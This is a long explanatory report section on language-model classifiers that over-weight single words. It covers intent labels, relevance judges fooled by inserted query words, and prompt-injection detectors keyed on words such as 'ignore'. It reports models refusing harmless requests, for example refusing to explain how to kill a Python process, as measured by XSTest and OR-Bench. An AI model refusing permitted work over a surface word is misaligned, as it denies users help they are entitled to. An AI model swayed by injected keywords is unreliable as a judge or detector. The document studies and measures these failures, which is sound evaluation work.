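Some designers guard against the error without reporting that it occurred. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two search queries belonged to the same research task. The prompt required a "no" for queries that came from different questions, even if they shared a broad word such as "health" or "economy". A second prompt in the paper, for classifying the intent of a whole search session, gives phrases such as "how to" and "fix error" as examples of "procedural" intent. A model that gave those phrases too much weight could label "how to pronounce Leicester" procedural, although the user wants a single fact.

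### Astronomy queries labelled as geographic

Ilyankou and colleagues report a case closer to the hypothetical geographic assistant. Their labels, "geospatial" and "non-geospatial", describe the knowledge needed to answer a query rather than what the user wants done, so the task is related to intent classification but not the same. After checking labels from Llama-3.1 by hand, they trained a much smaller classifier on 1,200 queries and ran it on all 1.01 million queries. It labelled 181,827 of them geospatial. When the researchers grouped these by meaning, one group of 1,045 queries was mostly about astronomy, such as "what is the nearest planet to earth". Their definition of geospatial covers only features on Earth, so most of that group was mislabelled.

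They suggest that the classifier had not seen such queries in training. The words may also have contributed, because "nearest" and "earth" are common in real geographic questions. Both explanations can be true, because if the training set contains no astronomy, the classifier has no examples in which "nearest" applies to planets. The prompt for Llama-3.1 stated that astronomical questions were not geospatial, but the small classifier never received that instruction and could learn the exception only from examples.

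Two smaller groups fit the same pattern. One was 440 queries about locations in video games ("where do i find quarried stone skyrim"), although the definition excludes fictional places. The other was 237 queries about the origins of names, such as "where does the name ireland come from". The prompt for Llama-3.1 gave an almost identical question about Missouri as an example of a non-geospatial query. The three groups together make up less than 1% of the queries labelled geospatial, so they hardly affect the study's totals. They would matter more to an assistant whose users often asked about planets or games.

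Other results suggest that the classifier did not rely on spatial words alone. It correctly labelled "near impossible", "keep your distance" and "not my area of expertise" as non-geospatial when Ilyankou and colleagues tested it on phrases they had invented. However, they published only a selection of correctly classified phrases, so the failure rate is unknown.

Their word counts give a rough measure of how strongly "where" predicts the label. It is the first word of 15.8% of the queries labelled geospatial (about 28,700) and 0.8% of the others (about 6,600). The classifier therefore labelled about 81% of the queries beginning with "where" as geospatial, which makes the word a strong cue. It is unknown how many of the remaining 19% or so were labelled correctly, because people checked only a small sample of the labels.

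### Relevance judgements and the words of the query

The best experiments on cue words come from relevance judgement, in which a model rates how well a passage answers a search query. The cue words are the query's own words. A passage that contains them is more likely to be relevant, but it can contain all of them without answering the query.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 4,222 passages. Professional judges had rated the passages for 129 queries on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The researchers counted ratings of 2 and 3 as relevant, and the judges had found 33% of the passages relevant. The table shows results for the five larger models with the simplest of three prompts. The last two columns give the average share of the query's words that appeared in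 the passage.

| Model | Passages labelled relevant | Precision of "relevant" | Precision of "not relevant" | Query words in false positives | Query words in true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% | 78% | 68% |
| Command R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% | 75% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% | 81% | 71% |

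Most of these models called far too many passages relevant, so their "not relevant" labels were much more reliable than their "relevant" ones. GPT-4o did not overuse the "relevant" label, but 31% of those labels were still wrong.

In all nine models, the false positives contained more of the query's words than either the true negatives or the true positives did. The true positives contained 73% or 74% of the words, and the false negatives contained fewer, between 61% and 72%. Over-weighting would produce this pattern, because a model would wrongly accept passages that contain the words and miss relevant ones that lack them. But passages that share more words with a query also tend to be closer to it in topic, which makes them harder to judge for other reasons.

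To separate the two explanations, Alaofi and colleagues added query words to passages that did not answer the query. Some passages consisted of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of English texts. Others were real passages that both the professional judges and the model under test had rated irrelevant, 50 for each combination of model and prompt. They inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words separately at random positions. The correct rating was still 0 for every passage.

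With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 14 of the 53 nonsense passages (26%), one per query, "perfectly relevant" after the researchers inserted the whole query. It made fewer errors when they scattered the query's words through the passage, and when they used either of two longer prompts. It made more errors on the real passages, but these were less severe, and most of the wrong ratings were 1. GPT-4o did particularly well on the nonsense passages. Most of the other models made mistakes to varying degrees.

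The model had rated the real passages correctly before the experiment inserted the query's words, so a changed rating on these passages counts as over-weighting. However, the experiment inserted several words at once, and the labels were relevance ratings rather than intents.

Ordinary accuracy checks only partly predicted the problem. Alaofi and colleagues compared each model's errors in these tests with its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the human judges that corrects for chance. The correlation was −0.68, so models that agreed more with people usually made fewer of these errors, but there were exceptions. The simplest prompt, in particular, gave good agreement but poor results on inserted words.

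### Repetitions on newer models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, repeated the test on Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B, and tested the effect of shared words separately from that of shared meaning. They took passages that both people and the model had rated irrelevant and added one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using its words, stating that "these orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size. Another mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together. A third was the query itself.

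The models differed widely. Gemma rated most passages "perfectly relevant" once they contained the query. It also gave similar ratings to the sentence that only listed the words and the sentence that answered the question. Qwen mostly kept its rating of 0 for the listed words, and both Qwen and Mistral were relatively robust to the full query. Yu and colleagues conclude that a full match with the query can override a judgement of meaning "in most cases", which is a stronger claim than the results for Qwen and Mistral support.

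When the added sentence answered the question in different words, most models rated the passage 1 or 2, and rarely 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words, which may be too harsh. On the scale that Alaofi and colleagues used, 3 is for a passage dedicated to the query, and 2 allows for an answer hidden among other material. An otherwise irrelevant passage that starts with one useful sentence fits the description of 2 quite well.

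The study also shows why a high rate of false positives is weak evidence of over-weighting. When choosing only between relevant and non-relevant, Qwen wrongly labelled 21% to 23% of ordinary passages relevant, but listing the query's words rarely misled it. The word-listing test may understate Qwen's sensitivity to those words, because it used only passages that Qwen had already rejected. Other surface features also affected the ratings. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning lowered the ratings of all four models.

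Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, found that adding the query's wording to passages also raised the rate of false positives for two larger open models from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. So the effect is not limited to models from 2023 and 2024, or to very small ones. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, and because Gemma and Qwen behaved differently, it is unsafe to assume that the strongest models behave like either.

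Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) conclude in *LLMs as Assessors* that Llama 3.1 8B's false positives have no strong association with the query's words, contrary to the findings of Alaofi and colleagues. Saha and colleagues asked the model to judge the relevance of Wikipedia articles that people had found irrelevant but search systems had ranked highly. It was right about only 30% of them. The researchers compared its estimated probability of relevance with BM25, a standard score that rises as a document contains more of the query's words, especially rare ones. The rank correlation was 0.26 on one set of queries and 0.28 on another, where 1 means that both scores put the articles in the same order.

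The conflict is smaller than it appears. Search systems had already selected these articles, so most probably shared many words with the query, and a correlation is usually weaker when nearly every case scores highly on one of the measures. Saha and colleagues also did not add or remove words, so a weak correlation across long articles can't rule out an effect like the one Alaofi and colleagues produced. It does suggest that word overlap explains only a small part of the differences in this model's ratings.

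Saha and colleagues found the opposite bias in two other models. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 78% to 83% of the same irrelevant articles but identified only 57% to 72% of the relevant ones, whereas Llama identified at least 90%. Some models therefore need checking mainly for false positives and others for misses.

Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, grouped queries and passages by meaning and compared the labels of four models, including GPT-4o, with human labels. Disagreement was concentrated in particular groups, most often where the query asked for a definition, concerned a policy or was ambiguous. Someone who saw the same word in many of those errors could easily blame the word rather than the difficulty of that type of query.

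### Labels for dataset search

Models can also give words too little weight. *DSEBench* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used GLM-3-Turbo, an inexpensive language model, to label training data for a dataset search engine. Each item consisted of a query, a dataset the user already had and a candidate dataset. The model judged whether the candidate was relevant to the query, with 73% accuracy, and whether it was similar to the user's dataset, with 69% accuracy.

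The researchers then discarded "relevant" labels where very few of the query's keywords appeared in the candidate, and "irrelevant" labels where an implausibly large share did. They filtered the similarity labels in much the same way, by comparing the text and tags of the two datasets. In a manual check of 3,378 items, accuracy rose to more than 85% for both relevance and similarity. The filtering left 122,585 of the 337,976 items the model had labelled.

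For this model and task, labels that agreed with the keywords were more likely to be correct. Many of the original errors must have been labels that contradicted the keywords, which is the opposite of over-weighting. But when the model wrongly labels a candidate relevant because it contains the keywords, the label and the keywords agree, so the filter doesn't remove the error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may also have removed good labels, and they don't report how many of the remaining errors were of each type.

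The same filter would be risky for intent labels. Applied to the geographic assistant, it could delete the correct label "other" for "map out my week" because the query contains "map", and keep an incorrect "map request" label. Average accuracy might still improve if most queries with "map" were map requests, but the filtered training data would contain fewer exceptions than users' queries do. *Competency Problems* describes this kind of selection.

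## Harmless requests labelled harmful because of one word

Chatbots, and filters that screen requests before they reach a chatbot, judge intent when they decide whether a request is harmful. False alarms caused by single words are better documented for these systems than for ordinary intent classifiers, because researchers have built test sets to provoke them.

The typical case is "how do I kill a Python process". "Kill" is the standard word for stopping a running program, so the user wants routine technical help. But the word is also a strong cue for violence, and a chatbot should refuse to help someone kill a person. The two requests differ only in the object of the verb. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 forum post reporting that Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused the Python question.

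### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 manually written safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Five types rely on alarming words or phrases: homonyms ("kill a Python process"), figures of speech ("kill time"), harmless targets ("kill weeds"), harmless contexts such as games ("build a weapon in Minecraft") and definitions ("What is armed robbery?"). Two more mix discrimination with nonsense, as in a question about why white grapes should not have children. The rest cover historical events, public information about people and institutions, and the private details of fictional characters.

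The researchers then made small edits that turned the safe questions into clearly unsafe ones, such as "kill a person". The edits produced 200 contrasts rather than 250, because two safe questions share each contrast in the discrimination and privacy types. The table shows how often the models refused. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer.

| Model | Safe, fully refused | Safe, partly refused | Unsafe, fully refused |
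|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Mistral 7B with no system prompt answered nearly all the safe questions, but it also answered most of the unsafe ones. Without the unsafe contrasts, it would look like the best model.

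With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in harmless contexts. It usually recognised the context. For example, when asked about the game Call of Duty, it declined to give advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". With figures of speech, it often rejected the literal meaning first and then answered the intended one. The alarming word therefore affected its responses even when the model had recognised the harmless context or meaning.

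Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests in Llama 2's safety training data, but they could not check because Meta has not published it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) similarly proposes that models also learn to refuse the harmless wording in harmful training examples. In its tests, the harmless queries that models refused had activations closer to those of this harmless wording than the queries they accepted did.

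GPT-4's errors fit the pattern less well. The model refused none of the homonyms or figures of speech, and most of its refusals concerned fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have wanted GPT-4 to be extremely careful about privacy.

Automated scoring of the responses also gave too much weight to single phrases. A simple program counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". By this count GPT-4 refused 13.2% of the safe questions, compared with 8.4% when the responses were scored by hand. The program wrongly counted GPT-4's answer to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with condolences.

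### OR-Bench

To build their test set, Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. After removing duplicates, they had the same model rewrite each request as five that were meant to sound alarming but be harmless. GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. Because these three models were themselves oversensitive to some keywords, the researchers had another model answer the rejected requests and restored those whose answers the three models classified as safe.

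The finished set has 80,000 harmless requests. About 1,000 of them, each refused by at least three leading models, form a hard subset. A separate set of 600 harmful requests shows whether a model answers everything.

Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Across successive versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, refusals on the hard subset of harmless requests fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful requests. Much of the difference between models therefore looks like a difference in their threshold for refusing.

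Refusal rates on the hard subset are a poor guide to everyday use, because its requests were selected based on whether models refused them. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard subset and 73% of the full set. Some of the requests labelled harmless are probably harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% were harmful before the vote, 1.8% would be harmful after it, or about 1,450 of the 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so the hard subset may contain a larger share of them.

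Many OR-Bench requests sound suspicious as a whole, such as one about legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered, so a refusal doesn't show that any one word caused it. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured the effect of single words. It took harmless requests from OR-Bench's hard subset that a model had refused, and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

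These changed decisions meet the definition of over-weighting. But the researchers used the model's activations to choose an influential word, so a typical word would have a smaller effect.

### NotInject

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a text so that a language model follows them instead of its user's. These instructions often tell the model to ignore earlier ones, so detectors treat the word "ignore" as a sign of prompt injection. A detector that gives the word too much weight can mislabel a harmless request, such as a programmer asking whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

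Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the NotInject test set from such cases. To find cue words, they ranked every word by its frequency in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of ordinary inputs, with rank 1 for the most frequent word. They then calculated

Δr(w) = rank of w in ordinary inputs − rank of w in attacks.

A large positive value means the word is much more prominent in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed unsuitable words, which left 113 cue words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless inputs, 113 each with one, two and three cue words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The table shows the percentage of inputs that five systems labelled correctly.

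| System | One cue word | Two | Three | Other harmless inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 97 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 76 | 48 | 46 | 86 | 49 |
| LakeraGuard | 90 | 93 | 80 | 91 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 86 | 79 | 91 | 79 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 28 |

ProtectAIv2 shows the clearest sign of over-weighting, because it handled other harmless inputs well but did much worse when they contained cue words. PromptGuard rejected most harmless inputs of any kind, so its scores near zero are weaker evidence that it over-weights cue words. LlamaGuard3 rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed most attacks.

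Accuracy usually fell as the number of cue words rose, but the words may not be the only reason, because the three groups also differ in subject. Everyday questions fall from 58 of the inputs with one cue word to 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. Technical questions may be harder for a detector to classify whatever words they contain.

The role of single words is easiest to see in a simple detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined one that adds up a weight for each word, and found high weights for "disregard", "system" and "instructions". The detector assigned a 0.85 probability of injection to a harmless request for help writing an attack-resistant system prompt. Two fine-tuned language models in the same study also raised false alarms on harmless inputs about security, but it is harder to establish why this happened.

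Ambiguous words cause only some of the false alarms on NotInject. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a manual review of one detector's errors, which attributed 20% to words with several meanings, 30% to harmless technical instructions and 26% to discussions of security or software platforms. In the last two groups, the detector may have confused the input's topic with its intent.

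Matching words alone works especially badly when real attacks are rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of posts on the code-hosting site GitHub for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After filtering, 116 of the 123 remaining candidates were false alarms, so precision was about 6%. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match and 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks.

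### Refusal of harmless requests in 2026

Current models pass most of the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts from over-refusal test sets, including XSTest, and found the classic sets close to saturated, meaning that they produce few refusals to measure. Detectors have improved on NotInject too, though some still raise more false alarms as the number of cue words increases. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite detector's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one cue word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5% (four inputs), and LLaDA-Guard had no false alarms.

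*aiXamine* (2026) scored models on OR-Bench, giving higher scores for fewer false refusals. Gemini 3 scored 91, Claude 4.5 scored 81 and GPT-5 scored 66. The much older GPT-4o scored 93, so newer models do not always make fewer false refusals.

The developers' own tests show very low rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The table compares the models without a system prompt (on the API, the interface for developers) and with the claude.ai system prompt.

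| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% | 98.79% |

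These figures leave out the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its models, which can also raise false alarms. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, some requests are passed to the older Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in a general benchmark, mostly science questions.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate in one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes results from another tester, Vals AI, which reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. This suggests that the subject of a request can be enough to cause a refusal, but it doesn't show that single words caused these refusals.

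### False alarms as the price of caution

Some false alarms may be worth accepting, as Röttger and colleagues point out, because a needless refusal makes a model less helpful but does not obviously cause harm. Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because of the model's hacking ability, and that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses.

The reasoning is sound when the intent is uncertain. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request and F the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)F, or

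p > F / (F + M).

If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse whenever the probability that a request is harmful is above 1%. Most of the requests it refuses could then be harmless, even if there is no mistake in its design.

Although this justifies a low threshold, it doesn't justify a bad estimate of p. Anyone who understands the question about the Python process would put the chance of harm below 1%. A classifier that refuses the question because of "kill" has overestimated p, and correcting that estimate would reduce false alarms without letting more harm through.

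Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce refusals of harmless requests with little loss of safety. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example refusals that contained both a stock apology and a reason. The model answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 71% when the apologies were removed from the training examples. The share of harmful requests it answered stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models and is less likely to refuse harmless ones.

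The trade-off still exists. All four Claude models in the table handled harmful requests more safely on claude.ai but also refused more harmless ones there. The system prompt probably caused this, although the two settings also differed in how often the models reasoned before answering. In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

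For most intent classifiers, caution is a weak reason to favour one label. Showing a map to someone who wanted a weekly plan protects no one. A team that wants to favour a label should be able to say which serious error it is avoiding.

### Using the same design for other intents

XSTest's design can be used for any label with an obvious cue word. It pairs each query that contains the word but lacks the intent with one that has both. The invented queries below adapt four of XSTest's prompt types to the assistant for geographic data.

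| XSTest type | Cue word without the intent | Cue word with the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Homonym | map a network drive for me (other) | map a bus route for me (map request) |
| Figure of speech | how can our village get on the map (other) | where is our village on the map (map request) |
| Harmless context | how do I make a map in Minecraft (other) | make me a map of Minehead (map request) |
| Definition | what is census data (explanation) | get me census data (data request) |

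The second column of queries reveals when a classifier avoids false alarms by hardly ever using the label, as LlamaGuard3 did with attacks. Scoring the pairs as well as the single queries also helps, because a classifier that labels every query "map request" gets half the queries in the first three rows right but none of the pairs.

NotInject compares word ranks, which is a simpler way to find cue words than the z-statistic, but one or two extra occurrences can move a rare word thousands of places. NotInject also shows that varying the number of cue words is useful, provided that the topics stay similar across the groups.

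Neither design covers queries that have the intent but lack the word, such as "where are the flood zones near Leeds". Estimating how often users will encounter the error also requires a sample of real queries, because a set of deliberately awkward ones doesn't show how common such queries are. If 40% of the awkward queries fail but only one real query in 200 resembles them, the error affects about 0.2% of traffic.

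## Building a small hand-labelled set and reading precision and recall

An auditor who has correct labels for a few hundred real queries can estimate how often a classifier makes mistakes and whether those mistakes cluster around one word. Suppose the assistant for geographic data has a log of 50,000 queries, 10,000 of which contain "map", and its team wants to check how well the model applies the label "map request".

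### Definitions with borderline cases

The people who label the queries need written definitions that give more space to borderline cases than to obvious ones. For "map request", the team might write that the user wants to see where something is, and add that "where are the flood zones near Leeds" counts, even without the word "map", but "map out my week" doesn't. The labellers also need a rule for queries that fit two labels, such as "Kent census map data". Using the same rule in the model's prompt matters more than which label the rule favours, because otherwise some of the "errors" will only be differences between two sets of definitions.

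Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, gave annotators this kind of guidance for checking a language model's labels. The labels described the topic, intent and expected answer form of texts about climate change. Adaptation and mitigation were easy to confuse, so the instructions defined adaptation as coping with effects that have already occurred or are unavoidable, and mitigation as reducing climate change itself.

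Some categories overlap however the instructions are written. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked how well language models sorted reports of AI security incidents into 20 categories. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation could count as misinformation, as weaponized abuse, or as an attack through images, video or audio. The category the classifier picks gains reports that could have gone to the other two.

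The team should test the definitions on queries it didn't use to write them. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built their categories from 250 hand-coded examples and tested GPT-4 on the same 250. They also reworded the definitions after looking at the errors, so their reported accuracy of 73% is probably higher than it would be on new queries.

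### A random sample and a sample rich in the cue word

The main sample should be random, with every query in the log equally likely to be selected. The team draws 200 queries, and 40 of them contain "map". That is too few to study the exceptions closely, so the team draws another 100 at random from the queries that contain the word. It records which sample each query came from, because pooling the two would skew the overall rates.

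Taking only one query per user is best, since the same person's queries tend to resemble each other. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives an approximation for how much this matters. If each user contributes B queries, and ρ measures how similar the classifier's performance is within one user, the variance of an estimate grows by a factor of

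1 + ρ(B − 1).

If ρ is 0.1 and each user contributes three queries, the factor is 1.2, so 200 queries carry as much information as about 167 independent ones. If each user contributes 30, the same 200 queries carry as much information as about 51 independent ones.

Another option is to sample by the model's own labels. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) sampled 200 chatbot sessions from each combination of intent and experimental condition, 1,600 in all, so that even rare intents had enough examples. This works well for estimating precision, because the sampled sessions with a given label are a random sample of everything the model gave that label. Recall is harder to estimate, because the misses are among the sessions with other labels, and those sessions need weighting by how common each label is.

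*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) instead sampled health conversations in proportion to how often the model predicted each of 12 intents. Proportional sampling needs no weights within a country, but 25 conversations per country include few examples of a rare intent.

### Labelling without the model's answer

Two people should label every query independently, without first seeing the model's label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of seeing a model's suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. Crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 quotations from community discussions about health and vaccines, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions didn't save time, but they raised the models' measured scores. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama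 3.1 70B's rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Those themes were subjective, and the effect may be smaller for clear intents. But an audit of over-weighting depends on queries where "map request" looks plausible but is wrong, and a suggested label is likely to sway people most on those queries.

For Lambros and Wilson's hand-labelled set, one reviewer labelled 1,200 incident reports from their text alone, then looked at the votes of three language models and made a final decision. The blind labels disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time, and the final labels only 46%, so the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer in at least 29% of cases. Some of those changes were probably corrections and some may have been deference to the models, but with only one reviewer, we can't tell which were which. Lambros and Wilson call the single reviewer the central limitation of their work.

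### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two labellers agree that 27 of the 200 random queries are map requests and that 165 are not. They disagree on eight, five of which only the first person calls map requests and three of which only the second does. They agree on 192 of 200, or 96%, but they would often agree by chance because most queries are clearly something else. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

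Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The first person used the label for 16% of queries and the second for 15%, so

pₑ = 0.16 × 0.15 + 0.84 × 0.85 = 0.738

and κ = (0.96 − 0.738) / (1 − 0.738) ≈ 0.85.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Similar raw agreement can give very different kappas. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found 82% agreement between its classifier and a person, with a kappa of 0.78. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found 81% agreement for the labels "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing", but a kappa of 0.55. Chance agreement was 17% for the 12 health intents in the first study, and the figures from the second imply about 58% for its three labels.

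Kappa can also be high for the whole sample but low for the queries that the audit is about. If all eight disputes in the invented sample concern queries containing "map", the labellers agree on only 32 of those 40 queries, and kappa for them is 0.57. The definitions then need more work for those queries.

Agreement between people also provides a baseline for judging the model's score. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a model to label how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On one distinction, kappa was 0.52 between the model and a person and 0.54 between two people, which suggests that the main difficulty was the distinction itself. To save work, the second person labelled only 100 of the 320 responses.

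After calculating kappa, the labellers settle their disputes by discussion or ask a third person to decide. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues had three people judge every item and then reconciled the differences. Discarding queries that remain ambiguous, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did with a few of theirs, tends to make the classifier look better because it removes hard cases, so it is safer to report the results with and without them. In the invented example, three of the eight disputed queries turn out to be map requests, which brings the total to 30.

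### Splitting the results by the cue word

The model labels 44 of the 200 queries "map request", and 27 of those labels are correct. The table uses the abbreviations introduced earlier, plus TN (true negative) for a query that is not labelled "map request" either by hand or by the model.

| Queries | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 27 | 17 | 3 | 153 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
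| 40 with "map" | 24 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 160 without "map" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 153 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The last two rows show that the model gives the label to every query that contains "map", including all 16 that are not map requests, and misses half of the map requests that lack the word. The first row alone suggests only that the model finds nearly all map requests but uses the label too freely, which would make a generally stricter prompt seem like the natural fix. Such a prompt could make the model miss more of the map requests that lack the word, and it could remove only one false positive among the queries without "map".

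A plain keyword rule, scored on the same queries, is a useful baseline. A rule that returns "map request" whenever a query contains "map" would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.69. The model scores a little higher, but the two disagree on only four of the 200 queries. Keyword rules don't always do this well. Groen and colleagues used keyword patterns to find comments about qualities such as security in app reviews. Precision ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the quality, and recall was low.

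Close agreement with a keyword rule is a strong reason to suspect over-weighting, though confirming it still takes minimal pairs.

Kappa doesn't reveal the pattern either. It is 0.67 between the model and the settled human labels, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, yet the model mislabelled every exception containing "map". Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against treating high agreement as permission to analyse a model's labels as if people had assigned them. In simulations with yes/no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk of spurious findings but didn't eliminate it. If students say "map out my essay" more often than other users do, the model's labels would exaggerate students' interest in maps.

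### Confidence intervals

Another random sample of 200 queries would give somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the sample, and a good method produces intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time. For precision and recall, a suitable choice is the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

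Here p̂ is the measured share, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Of the 200 labelled queries, n counts only the 44 that the model labelled "map request" for precision, and only the 30 true map requests for recall.

| Measure | Correct / n | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all queries | 27 / 44 | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.74 |
| Recall, all queries | 27 / 30 | 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.97 |
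| Precision, with "map" | 24 / 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| Precision, without "map" | 3 / 4 | 0.75 | 0.30 to 0.95 |
| Recall, with "map" | 24 / 24 | 1.00 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Recall, without "map" | 3 / 6 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.81 |

The textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly here. It gives an impossible upper limit of 1.01 for overall recall, and an interval from 1.00 to 1.00 for recall on queries with "map", despite there being only 24 examples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticises the formula for the same reason. In Anglin's simulations, with fewer than 50 cases and high true scores, some of the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value 60% of the time or less. Arawjo's simulations also favour the Wilson interval for a single yes/no measure on 15 to 100 items.

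F1 needs a different method because it combines precision and recall. Many researchers use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labelled queries with replacement and measures how much the score varies. On small sets, the simplest version tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Anglin corrects this by adding one imaginary query to each of the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN) before resampling.

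The Wilson formula can also give an interval for F1, because F1 depends only on the share J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), through F1 = 2J / (1 + J). In the example, J is 27/47, with a Wilson interval of 0.43 to 0.70. Converting the two ends gives an interval for F1 of 0.60 to 0.83.

### Combining the two samples

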